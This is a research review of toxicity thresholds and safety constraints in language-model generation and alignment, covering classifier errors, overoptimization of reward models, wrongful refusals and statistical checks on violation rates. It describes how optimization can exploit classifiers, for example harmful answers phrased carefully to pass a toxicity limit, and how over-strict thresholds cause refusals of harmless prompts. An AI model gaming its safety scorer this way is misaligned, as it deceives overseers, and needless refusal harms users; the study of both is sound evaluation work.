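Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.09 removes no text, because none scores between those numbers. Lowering it from 0.09 to 0.07 removes K, which made up 60% of the passing output. The loss therefore depends on where the model's texts fall on the classifier's scale, which differs from prompt to prompt. These figures assume exact sampling. An inexact method, such as MuCoLa, can cause further losses.

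### Four thresholds on 100 prompts

Kumar and colleagues ran MuCoLa with four toxicity thresholds on about 100 of their test prompts, with the same setup as in their main experiment.

| Threshold | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Judged grammatical | Dist-1 | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.268 | 0.351 | 32.1 | 87.5% | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.352 | 33.0 | 87.5% | 0.58 | 0.85 |
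| 0.1 | 0.158 | 0.320 | 31.2 | 86.3% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.094 | 0.302 | 28.8 | 87.1% | 0.55 | 0.82 |

Toxicity clearly fell between the loosest threshold and the strictest. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each toxicity probability is 0.03 to 0.04, and the total drop of 0.174 is more than three times the standard error of the difference. The individual steps are less certain. Going from 0.3 to 0.1 lowered the figure by 0.042, which is less than the standard error of that difference, so this test can't show whether 0.1 is any safer than 0.3. (A share of exactly 100 prompts would be a whole percentage. Figures such as 26.8% suggest that the number was slightly different or that these are averages over several runs.)

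Even the loosest threshold may have produced much of the reduction in toxic text. In the main experiment, GPT-2 without constraints produced toxic text for 52% of prompts. If these 100 prompts are typical, a threshold of 0.5 lowered that rate by about 25 percentage points, and all the further tightening lowered it by about 17 more.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that MuCoLa trades diversity for control but, unlike the methods they compare it with, does not trade fluency. Their evidence on fluency is that perplexity and grammaticality hardly changed between thresholds. But with the threshold fixed at 0.01, starting the search from zeros instead of random tokens raised perplexity from 28.8 to 35.3. That is a larger change than any between thresholds, so perplexity is unstable enough that the test could easily have missed a small loss of fluency.

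Low perplexity is also weak evidence of good writing. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues required sentences to contain four or five given words. MuCoLa's sentences had a perplexity of 23.5, compared with 28.6 for a rival method, NeuroLogic, but human raters scored NeuroLogic higher for fluency, 2.53 to 2.29 on a three-point scale. When the researchers asked for 50 tokens of positive text, one version of MuCoLa had a perplexity of 15.3, compared with 36.3 for GPT-2. But its text was less varied, with a Dist-1 score of 0.42 against GPT-2's 0.59, and a classifier judged fewer of its texts grammatical. In the threshold test, perplexity and the number of distinct words both fell at the stricter settings, as they would if the text had become slightly more repetitive.

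The loss of diversity in that test was small, about 5% for single words. Kumar and colleagues base their claim mainly on the sentiment experiments, where they made the requirement stricter by adding a second classifier rather than moving a threshold. For texts of 12 tokens, Dist-1 was 0.66 without constraints, 0.52 with either classifier and 0.46 with both. Grammaticality also fell, from 67% or 64% with one classifier, depending on the classifier, to 55% with both. At 20 tokens, the second classifier had no consistent effect on either measure. These results come from only 15 prompts, but they give reason to doubt that stricter requirements always leave fluency intact.

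### Formal words and missing content

Examples from the earlier method, MuCoCO, show how tightening can change a text. Kumar and colleagues used it to rewrite an informal sentence under five pairs of thresholds. In the original, the writer says that their father looks like Paul Newman and their ex looked like King Kong. The table shows the second half of each result.

| Minimum formality probability | Limit on the difference in meaning | What MuCoCO wrote about the ex |
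|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | "looks similar to King Kong" |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | "resembles a King Kong" |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | "possesses the qualities of King Kong approximately" |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | "appears like King King Kong" |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | "possesses similar King Kong resemblance" |

Someone asked to write a more formal sentence would not write any of the last three. The classifier has learned that words such as "possesses" are common in formal text, and the search adds them until the score is high enough. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration and add that tighter thresholds also remove some of the content, a loss that the similarity measures don't always detect. Tightening the limit on meaning did not help in this example, because the program met it by repeating a name or breaking the grammar.

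They picked this one sentence to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Their translation experiment measured a related drawback of imposing any formality threshold at all. BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one, fell from 42.1 to 37.5. Some of that drop is harmless, since a formal translation should use different words from an informal reference, but some of it reflects lost meaning. Given a French line about getting people out within a few minutes, MuCoCO produced "We will get them out of here" and left out the time. Adding a limit on the difference in meaning restored the missing words and raised BLEU to 39.8, but the share of formal translations fell from 30% to 23%.

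### When no text passes

If a threshold is strict enough, or conflicts with another requirement, a program may find no text that passes. Kumar and colleagues tested this by having MuCoLa generate positive text containing a word usually associated with negative text, or the reverse. It failed about 90% of the time.

They explain that the two constraints are incompatible in most cases. The constraints don't strictly contradict each other, though, because anyone can write a cheerful sentence with a gloomy word in it. In one success, MuCoLa recommended a book to "any monster or horror fan". The failures could have at least three causes. The sentiment classifier may label text as the wrong sentiment just because it contains the keyword, GPT-2 may hardly ever write such sentences, or the search may miss ones that exist. All three look the same to a user, but only the last is a reason to search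 for longer. Some of the successes were also poor. One continuation praised a country's largest brewery for its "brutal, amazing, and best-tasting best-beer".

A developer has to decide in advance what the system will do when no draft passes. If it refuses, the threshold holds but the user gets no answer. Refusals can rise quickly as the threshold tightens. Suppose a system writes up to ten drafts for each prompt. If 20% of the drafts for a prompt pass, it refuses 11% of the time. If a stricter threshold reduces the pass rate to 5%, it refuses 60% of the time, and at 1% it refuses 90% of the time. These refusals are wrongful when the prompt is harmless and the blocked drafts were acceptable. Which users receive wrongful refusals depends on whose language the classifier misjudges.

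A system can also relax the threshold in steps, for example from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 0.3, and release the first text that passes. The user gets an answer, but it may exceed the published limit. These exceptions occur on the prompts where the model is most likely to write something toxic. A developer can limit the risk by setting a maximum threshold and having the system refuse if no text meets it. With several constraints, relaxing can mean dropping some of them. MuCoCO tries eleven output lengths, and if no result meets every constraint, it returns the most probable one, even if another met more of the constraints.

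The remaining choice is to fall back on an unconstrained answer, as MuCoLa does. This preserves fluency, but the threshold no longer applies to that answer, and a stricter threshold can then be less safe overall. Suppose that with a loose threshold the search succeeds for 95% of prompts and 1% of the resulting texts are toxic. With a strict threshold it succeeds for only 70%, but 0.1% of those texts are toxic. If 10% of fallback answers are toxic, then 1.45% of all answers are toxic with the loose threshold and 3.07% with the strict one. A developer who uses a fallback therefore needs to count how often it is used at each threshold.

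### Computing time

Kumar and colleagues report that MuCoLa takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary generation, because it revises the whole text up to 250 times and runs the language model and the classifier forward and backward each time. If scoring drafts takes little time, rejection sampling would be faster on average whenever more than about one draft in 15 passes. MuCoLa is worth its extra computation only for prompts and thresholds where fewer drafts pass than that.

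MuCoCO is slower still, taking about 90 minutes to process some 1,200 sentences one at a time on one graphics card, or 4.5 seconds each. FUDGE took about 20 minutes with a single constraint, and an ordinary search without constraints took two to five minutes. Kumar and colleagues expected larger batches and lower numerical precision to speed up MuCoCO but did not test this.

Tightening the threshold enough to halve the pass rate doubles the expected time for rejection sampling. MuCoLa limits the number of steps in each run, so a threshold that is hard to meet leads to more restarts and eventually more fallback answers. Extra constraints also take memory. On a 24-gigabyte card, the longest text MuCoLa could handle fell from 1,000 tokens with no constraint to 200 with a constraint that used two more language models the size of GPT-2 Large.

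### One-shot alignment and the price of safety

Training moves the computing cost to the period before release, but a stricter limit still costs helpfulness. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, describe a method that makes this cost unusually easy to calculate. Their constraint is a margin b by which the new model must be safer on average than the original one:

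E_new[S(x, y)] − E_original[S(x, y)] ≥ b

Here S is a safety score, equal to minus the cost. The method has four steps:

1. The original model writes many responses to each prompt, and ready-made models score them for helpfulness and safety.
2. A program finds the multiplier λ that should produce the margin b, using the same kind of one-number minimization as LARA.
3. The program gives each response a combined score of R + λ · S. For each pair of responses to a prompt, it picks a winner at random, with a probability of σ(difference in combined scores) for the first response.
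4. DPO trains the language model on these artificial preferences.

Unlike Safe RLHF, this method fixes λ before training starts, so the developer trains the language model only once for each margin.

A margin is convenient when people have only compared responses, because comparisons show which response is safer but not where zero lies on the scale. However, it does not determine how safe the new model will be. With a margin of 5, a model that starts at an average cost of 2 must reach −3, but one that starts at 6 only has to reach 1.

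Huang and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B for eight margins, using 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts to find the multipliers. They then measured how much safety improved on a test set.

| Multiplier λ | Predicted improvement in safety | Measured improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
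| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, and in the other two cases the model was slightly safer than predicted. At the strictest margin, the prediction lies at the very top of the interval, so that model probably fell a little short of the prediction.

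The multiplier in the table is the shadow price of the margin, meaning the amount of the training objective (reward minus the penalty for moving away from the original model) that the best model gives up for one more unit of safety. It is 0.50 at a margin of 1.20 and 2.00 at a margin of 5.39. Summing the multiplier over each range shows that raising the margin from −1.42 to 1.20 lowers the objective by about 0.8, or 0.3 per unit of safety, while raising it from 1.20 to 5.39 lowers the objective by about 4, or roughly 1 per unit. These are estimates for the ideal model, but the trained models followed the same trend. Those with larger multipliers were safer and less helpful, according to both the scoring models and GPT-4 Turbo.

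The calculation works only if some model can exceed the required margin. If a model that always gave the safest available response would still miss the margin on average, the program will raise λ forever. Small samples cause a milder version of this problem because they contain few very safe responses. Huang and colleagues found that with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the program set the multiplier too high, particularly for strict margins. The resulting model would be safer than the developer intended, but less helpful.

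Some answers can also be bad even when the average is high. For a user who wanted to write a phishing email, the model with the largest multiplier generated a warning that this was illegal, followed by a description of how such emails imitate those from a real company.

### Correcting the multiplier after training

The one-shot calculation finds the right multiplier for an ideal model that can give every response exactly the intended probability. A real network only approximates this, so its safety can miss the target. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, therefore measure the trained model and correct the multiplier:

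λ ← max(0, λ − step size × (measured improvement − b))

The multi-shot method starts with the one-shot multiplier λ, trains the model, updates λ, and repeats. If the margin is 5 and the model improves by only 4, a step size of 0.1 raises λ by 0.1. In the experiments, this method makes the same number of passes over the training data as the one-shot method. The extra work is writing and scoring 64 new responses for each of 600 prompts in every round.

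Zhang and colleagues compared the one-shot and multi-shot methods on Alpaca-7B with margins from 3 to 9. The multi-shot models came closer to the margin every time. The one-shot models tended to fall short of the smaller margins and overshoot the larger ones. A model that overshoots gives up helpfulness for safety that nobody required. Huang and colleagues used the same starting model, scoring models and dataset but did not find this pattern of errors, so the direction of the error probably depends on details of the training.

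The multi-shot models were also more helpful at the same level of safety, and safer at the same helpfulness. At a margin of 5, they gave fewer extremely unsafe responses, which may not show up in an average. The models that guided the training also graded the results, as in Huang and colleagues' main test.

Zhang and colleagues prove that both methods approach the ideal model as the network becomes better at representing arbitrary distributions. If ν measures how far it is from doing so, the largest possible error in safety is proportional to √ν, so halving that error requires cutting ν to a quarter. The limit they prove is tighter for the one-shot method unless the two methods end up with very different multipliers. The evidence for preferring repeated training therefore comes from the experiments rather than the theorems.

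In a further experiment, LLaMA2-7B was trained to be more helpful while meeting separate margins for harmlessness and humor. It generally met both margins closely. When the two margins were equal, helpfulness changed as follows.

| Required gain in both harmlessness and humor | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | +1.11 |
| 0.3 | +0.99 |
| 0.4 | +0.91 |
| 0.5 | +0.78 |
| 1.0 | −0.02 |

At a margin of 1.0, the constraints eliminated the gain in helpfulness that training would otherwise have brought. Most of the loss seems to come from the harmlessness constraint. With the harmlessness margin at 0.3, raising the humor margin from 0.3 to 1.2 reduced the gain in helpfulness by only 0.15. Raising the harmlessness margin from 0.3 to 0.7, with a slightly lower humor margin, reduced it by 0.39. The three scores come from different models, so a unit of humor is not comparable with a unit of harmlessness.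 Small differences between the 14 pairs of margins tested may be noise.

Zhang and colleagues write that larger models still need testing. Average helpfulness also doesn't show how the loss is spread across users' questions. A model that answers every question slightly less well can have the same average as one that refuses a tenth of harmless questions and answers the rest as before. The second outcome can happen when the cost model rejects safe text, as Pandit and colleagues found with the Safe RLHF cost model. To distinguish the two outcomes, a developer can give the model trained at each margin the same set of harmless prompts, including some with alarming words, and count the refusals.

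## When the classifier is wrong

A stricter threshold is worth its drawbacks only if lower scores mean less harm, and MuCoLa's main experiment shows how far scores and harm can diverge. Kumar and colleagues required a toxicity score below 0.01 from their own classifier. For 8.8% of prompts, Perspective still gave at least one of the 25 continuations a score above 0.5.

### Two classifiers, one text

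The test had 10,000 prompts, so Perspective flagged at least 880 of the 250,000 continuations. Some of these may never have met the threshold, because MuCoLa returns an unconstrained sample when its search keeps failing. If every prompt carried the same risk, Perspective would flag GPT-2's ordinary continuations about eight times as often as MuCoLa's, so the whole 8.8% could be explained if one in eight of MuCoLa's continuations were unconstrained samples. A smaller share would be enough if the search fails mostly on prompts that lead to toxic text.

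A failing text may get through another way. Kumar and colleagues don't mention the threshold when they describe how the program picks a text after a run reaches its last step, but their pseudocode chooses only among texts that meet every constraint.

The remaining flagged texts passed one classifier and failed the other, and either classifier could be wrong. MuCoLa's classifier was right on about 93% of forum comments, which differ from 20-token fragments written by GPT-2. But Perspective could produce the same result by misjudging only about 0.4% of harmless texts. The human evaluation doesn't show which was wrong, because annotators only compared the toxicity of a MuCoLa text with that of a DExperts text. A tie could mean that both were harmless or that both were equally toxic.

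The 8.8% also leaves out any toxic text that both classifiers missed. MuCoLa's classifier was trained on comments published by Jigsaw, which also built Perspective, so the two classifiers probably miss some of the same toxic text.

The sentiment experiment gives clearer evidence because Kumar and colleagues varied the training data. They trained one constraint classifier on film reviews and another on Yelp reviews, then used three separate classifiers to evaluate the output. The table shows the percentage of 20-token texts that each evaluator labeled positive.

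| Method | Training data for the constraint | Evaluator trained on film reviews | Evaluator trained on Yelp | Evaluator trained on 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no constraint | None | 46.7 | 47.7 | 61.3 |
| DExperts | Film reviews | 91.2 | 83.4 | 95.4 |
| MuCoLa | Film reviews | 84.6 | 77.5 | 88.0 |
| MuCoLa | Yelp | 83.0 | 83.6 | 83.0 |
| MuCoLa, both classifiers | Both | 93.7 | 91.0 | 96.0 |
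| MuCoLa, prompt only | None | 87.3 | 91.0 | 93.0 |

The film and Yelp evaluators nearly agree on GPT-2's ordinary text. When the constraint came from film reviews, the film evaluator accepted 7.1 percentage points more of MuCoLa's texts than the Yelp evaluator did. It also accepted more texts from the other methods trained on film reviews. In the last row, the constraint used GPT-2's own response to the words "positive" and "negative" instead of a classifier trained on reviews, and the film evaluator was stricter than the Yelp evaluator. Part of the apparent success therefore seems to come from the constraint and the evaluator having learned the same patterns.

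Kumar and colleagues also report the reverse effect, in which constraints trained on Yelp do worse on the film evaluator. For MuCoLa the gap is only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance because each figure comes from 300 texts.

The problem occurred even with a classifier that was accurate on ordinary reviews. The Yelp-trained constraint classifier was right on about 98% of Yelp's test reviews, but a separate evaluator, also trained on Yelp, accepted only 83.6% of the text that MuCoLa generated to satisfy the constraint classifier. Requiring approval from both constraint classifiers raised the evaluator's acceptance rate to 96%, because unsuitable text then passed only if two classifiers trained on different data both got it wrong.

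### How optimization finds the errors

Even simple filtering concentrates a classifier's mistakes in the text that passes, because every toxic draft that passes is one the classifier missed. Suppose a classifier passes 90% of harmless drafts and wrongly passes 10% of toxic ones. If 3% of the drafts for a prompt are toxic, about 0.3% of those that pass are toxic. If 90% of the drafts for another prompt are toxic, half of those that pass are toxic. The classifier and threshold are the same in both cases, but the second prompt produces many more toxic drafts for the classifier to miss.

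A gradient search can also find misclassified text that the language model would almost never produce by itself. The gradient shows which changes lower the score, whether or not they make the text less harmful. For example, if polite phrases are common in harmless comments, adding one to an insult may lower its score without making it less insulting.

This problem is obvious in the disfluent sentences that Kumar and colleagues got in early tests of MuCoCO and in the garbled ones that MuCoLa produced without projection. MuCoLa's energy includes the language model's own probability, so the garbled text had wrongly scored well under both the language model and the classifier. Threshold annealing and projection helped restore fluency, but the classifier can still miss toxicity in fluent text, and this error is harder to notice.

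Researchers who train models on human feedback call the general problem overoptimization. A reward model only approximates what people want, so raising its score helps at first but can later do harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, which avoided the expense of constantly asking people. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's labels, so they could optimize against a proxy and check the result against the gold model.

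*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual outcome, in which the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score rises and then often falls. Larger proxies and more training data reduce the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, lists several possible causes, such as a reward model that can't represent people's preferences or that overfits its training data. According to the textbook, which of these causes produce the failures is an open question.

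### Whether stopping at a threshold helps

In principle, a threshold should reduce overoptimization because it stops favoring lower scores once a text passes. Minimization continues to favor them, even in the range where they may no longer mean less toxic text.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) examines limited optimization in a small model whose results can be calculated exactly. The true reward starts at 0.31. One faulty proxy overrates outputs that are rare and bad. As unrestricted optimization against this proxy gets stronger, the true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. With a restricted method, which can choose only from a narrow family of distributions, the true reward ends at 0.60. But if the proxy overrates an output that is already common, the true reward under the restricted method can fall to 0.04 while the proxy score is 0.87.

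A toxicity threshold has a similar weakness, although the restriction in this example applies to the distributions the method can reach, not to the score. Rejection sampling keeps the model's proportions among passing texts, so it does not favor strange, rare errors. But it also does not remove a common kind of toxic text that the classifier misses. If only half of the model's output passes, that kind of text becomes twice as frequent.

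A very low threshold also brings back much of the pressure that a threshold is supposed to remove. In the classifier's raw output, a threshold of 0.01 is more than twice as far below the neutral point as a threshold of 0.1. Setting the threshold to zero is the same as minimizing the classifier's score.

MuCoLa was tested at four thresholds. From the loosest to the strictest, the limit became fifty times stricter, but the share of prompts with a flagged continuation fell by only about two thirds, so the internal score greatly overstates the improvement that Perspective measured. The two measures still moved in the same direction, so the test gives no clear sign that MuCoLa had reached the point where further tightening backfires.

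Text may also cluster just below the limit, because a search that starts with a failing text can stop as soon as the text passes. Suppose that one in ten ordinary drafts scoring 0.099 is toxic, and that a system revises ten other drafts, six of them toxic, from a score of 0.6 to 0.099. If half of the revisions to the toxic drafts only hide the toxicity from the classifier, three of the ten are still toxic, which is three times the rate among ordinary drafts with the same score.

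In training, the main objective can keep pushing texts toward the limit. Suppose that a model can give three responses to a harmful request.

| Response | Helpfulness reward | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Harmful answer in careful language | 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Harmful answer in plain language | 3.0 | 0.60 |

A threshold of 0.1 selects the harmful answer in careful language. A penalty on the score with a weight above 22.5 would select the refusal, because the classifier still rates the careful answer as slightly worse. The threshold ignores this difference, which is useful here. If the classifier gave the careful answer a score of 0.001, though, the penalty would fail too.

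### Stopping where the score loses its value

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether thresholds can prevent overoptimization. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday human conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. Two scores guided the training. METEOR measures how closely the generated line matches the original one, allowing for synonyms. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines to the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 if not.

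Moskovitz and colleagues first trained models to maximize one score at a time and measured the results with a separate evaluation score. As each training score increased, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the turning points "proxy points". Because the two training scores affect each other, they also fitted a surface to all the measurements and looked for its highest point. They used the values at that point, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, as thresholds.

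They then compared several ways of training.

| What training tries to do | Requirement on the two scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize a fixed weighted sum of the scores, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | None | Worse than the two best threshold methods |
| Stay close to the original model | Each at least at its threshold | Among the two best |
| Stay close to the original model | Each exactly at its threshold | Slightly the best at the end |
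| Maximize a weighted sum of the scores | Each no higher than its threshold | Worse than the other threshold methods |

The comparison was reasonably fair because the researchers used ten trial runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the thresholds. When they trained for three times as long, the method that held both scores at their thresholds was also more stable than the fixed weights.

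Raising both thresholds by 10% pushed the scores past the point where they were useful and made the results worse. Lowering both by 10% sped up early progress but led to a lower final level. Thresholds found by studying each score separately also did worse than the pair found jointly, so a toxicity limit that works well alone might need to change when a developer adds a second requirement.

MuCoLa has the same form as the second row, since it is designed to stay close to the language model while meeting a requirement on a score. In Moskovitz and colleagues' experiment, the intent score kept rising above its threshold under that rule, which may explain why the method finished slightly behind the one in the third row. A minimum requirement removes the direct reward for exceeding the threshold, but other parts of training can still raise the score. The rule in the last row forbids exceeding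 the threshold, yet it did less well, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. Its objective rewards raising the same scores that its constraints hold down.

This is good evidence that a well-placed threshold can prevent overoptimization, but weaker evidence about safety. The evaluation score was an average of six automatic measures, three of similarity to the original line and three of variety and length. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these measures because optimizing the two training scores too far makes them worse, not because they match human preferences. No people judged the conversations, and neither training score measured toxicity.

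Finding the thresholds also required repeated access to the evaluation score. For toxicity, a developer would need people to label output at many thresholds. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation by adjusting the thresholds during a single longer run, but this method still uses the evaluation score. They add that few pairs of thresholds were achievable in their task, so the search may have started near a good pair.

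This method can give a different threshold from one based on how serious mistakes would be. Suppose the seriousness of mistakes justifies a limit of 0.01, but the classifier can't distinguish harmful from harmless text below 0.05. Tightening the limit from 0.05 to 0.01 then makes the output worse without making it safer, so the developer needs a better classifier.

### The same score, different quality

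Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tested larger models in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* and found a problem with relying on the score alone. They trained Alpaca-7B against three proxy reward models with between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters. A gold model based on Llama3-8B had labeled the data for all three.

Dai, Chen and colleagues tested the constrained training from Moskovitz and colleagues, among other methods. It held the proxy's score near the threshold, as intended, but the gold score kept changing. This can happen because many different models have the same average proxy score, and training can drift from one to another. Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that the proxy's score may not be enough to show when overoptimization begins.

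Their explanation is that training leads the model to write text unlike anything the proxy learned from. They called a response "unsupported" if it contained a token that practically never appeared at that point in the proxy's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons involving supported responses, but on only 58.10% of those involving unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on.

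Their remedy leaves the rewards for familiar text unchanged and gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value. The gold score then kept rising during training and ended higher than with any other method they tested. A developer could add a similar requirement to a toxicity threshold, so that a text passes only if it scores below the limit and resembles the classifier's training data. The requirement would not catch errors on familiar text, and a proxy that is right 76% of the time makes many of them. It could also block harmless text in dialects that are rare in the training data.

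Another option is to use several classifiers and apply the limit to the highest toxicity score. A toxic text then passes only if all of them score it below the limit. Dai, Chen and colleagues tested the equivalent for reward models, using the lowest of four scores, and still saw overoptimization. All four models can overrate the same unfamiliar text. MuCoLa's two sentiment classifiers may have worked well together because they were trained on different kinds of reviews.

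All of these tests used a model in place of human judgment, and Dai, Chen and colleagues note that people's preferences vary more than a gold model's labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers to test the finished system with adversarial prompts and with human judgments not used in training.

### Harmless text with a high score

A classifier can also give high toxicity scores to text that people don't consider toxic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic toxicity scores with human ratings and found that, after strong measures to reduce toxicity, people often disagreed with the high scores that remained.

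This result can occur even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier flags 35 of 1,000 texts, of which 30 are toxic and five are harmless. A method then removes 27 of the toxic texts and leaves the five false alarms. The classifier now flags eight texts, three of them toxic, so the share of its flags that are correct falls from 86% to 38%. Some of the 880 or more MuCoLa texts that Perspective flagged may be false alarms of this kind.

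False alarms affect some groups more than others. Welbl and colleagues found that the same measures made language models worse at handling text about marginalized groups or in their dialects. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found similar damage when prompts used African American English or mentioned minority identities, and traced it to misleading patterns in the toxicity datasets. If many of the comments that name a group are abusive, a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of toxicity.

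A strict threshold can worsen the effect of a classifier's bias against mentions of certain groups. Suppose that naming a certain group adds 2 to the classifier's raw output. A harmless sentence that would otherwise score 0.005 then scores 0.036. It passes a limit of 0.1 but fails a limit of 0.01, while the same sentence about another group passes both. A sentence that would otherwise score 0.05 scores 0.28, so it fails even at 0.1.

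A lenient threshold has an advantage over minimization here. With a limit of 0.5, both sentences pass, so the constraint doesn't discourage using the group's name. A penalty on the score would make both sentences less likely even when they score below 0.5. The advantage shrinks as the limit falls, and at MuCoLa's limit of 0.01 it disappears for both sentences.

The findings of Welbl, Xu and their colleagues date from 2021, so they don't give error rates for the safety classifiers that developers use now. Pandit and colleagues' 2025 test of the Safe RLHF cost model showed that false alarms still occur, but that test covered alarming words, not dialects or groups. Overall accuracy can hide a high false-alarm rate for one group. If 2% of harmless texts mention a particular group and a classifier wrongly blocks half of them, its overall false-alarm rate rises by only one percentage point. A developer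 therefore has to measure false alarms separately for each group and dialect, at the threshold the system will use.

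## Checking that a threshold holds

Suppose a developer wants to use a sample to check that at most 1% of a model's outputs score above the chosen threshold. For now, a violation is any output that the classifier scores above that threshold.

### How much a clean sample shows

Let r be the true violation rate. If the outputs are independent, the probability that n of them all pass is (1 − r)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for r gives

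r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n sampled outputs contain no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the rate at which a sample of that size would have no violations 5% of the time. If the true rate were higher, a sample without violations would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Outputs checked, all clean | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
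| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If none of n sampled outputs is a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is close to 3/n for large n. Supporting a limit ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many clean outputs. Even if all 25 continuations of a prompt in a toxicity experiment are clean, the prompt's violation rate could still be as high as about one in nine.

If the sample contains violations, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding bound. With x violations among n outputs, the upper bound is the rate at which x or fewer violations would have a 5% chance:

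Σ_(k=0 to x) C(n, k) · r^k · (1 − r)^(n−k) = 0.05

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. To support a limit of 1%, a developer needs 299 outputs with no violations, 473 with one or 628 with two.

The developer has to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose the developer planned to check 299 outputs, found one failure, and then extended the sample to 473. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

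### From 8.8% of prompts to a rate per text

The 8.8% that Kumar and colleagues reported for MuCoLa is a share of prompts. If all prompts carry the same risk and their 25 continuations are independent, the rate r for a single continuation satisfies

1 − (1 − r)^25 = 0.088

so r = 1 − 0.912^(1/25), or about 0.37%. With 10,000 prompts, random variation in the 8.8% matters little, and would only move the result between about 0.34% and 0.39%.

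The assumption that prompts are alike matters much more. Suppose nine prompts in ten never lead to a toxic continuation. The remaining tenth would then need a rate of about 8.1% per continuation to produce the same 8.8%, and the overall rate would be 0.81%, more than twice the estimate for prompts that are alike. The published figure alone is consistent with any overall rate from 0.35%, if each affected prompt had exactly one toxic continuation, to 8.8%, if all 25 were toxic. A count of all the toxic continuations would give the overall rate without any assumption about the prompts.

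### Very rare outputs

Checking a threshold takes many samples when violations are rare. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) study the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They use a Clopper–Pearson interval, which splits the 5% error probability between a lower and an upper bound. If none of 25 sampled answers is harmful, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is 13.7%. Assigning the full 5% to the upper bound would lower it to 11.3%.

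To get a better lower bound, they search for harmful answers instead of waiting for them to appear:

1. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers and compare the model's internal states on the two groups. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with harmful text.
2. Starting from an empty answer, a program repeatedly extends the most promising unfinished text, favoring texts that are probable and whose internal states point in the harmful direction.
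3. When an unfinished text is already harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops extending it.

The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, because it counts only harmful answers and counts each one once. Even a poor search therefore gives a valid lower bound, though perhaps a very small one. The argument requires that a harmful text stays harmful however it continues. This may not hold for a toxicity score, because an insult can score high until the next sentence makes clear that the writer is quoting it to condemn it.

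In one test, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for only about 70 short answers, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave an interval of 0 to 4.9% for the probability of one. The search showed that this probability was at least 0.00006%. This proves that the model sometimes breaks the rule, but the upper bound still comes from sampling, so the method can't certify that violations happen less than 1% of the time.

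Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, try to estimate the rate itself. They first show why a single answer per prompt is weak evidence. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models, and had another model judge the answers. For each request, the table compares one answer, made by always choosing the most probable next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

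| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request costs too much for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal states to create an unsafe version, draw answers from that version, and correct for the change by giving each harmful answer y a weight of

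P(y|x) / P_unsafe(y|x)

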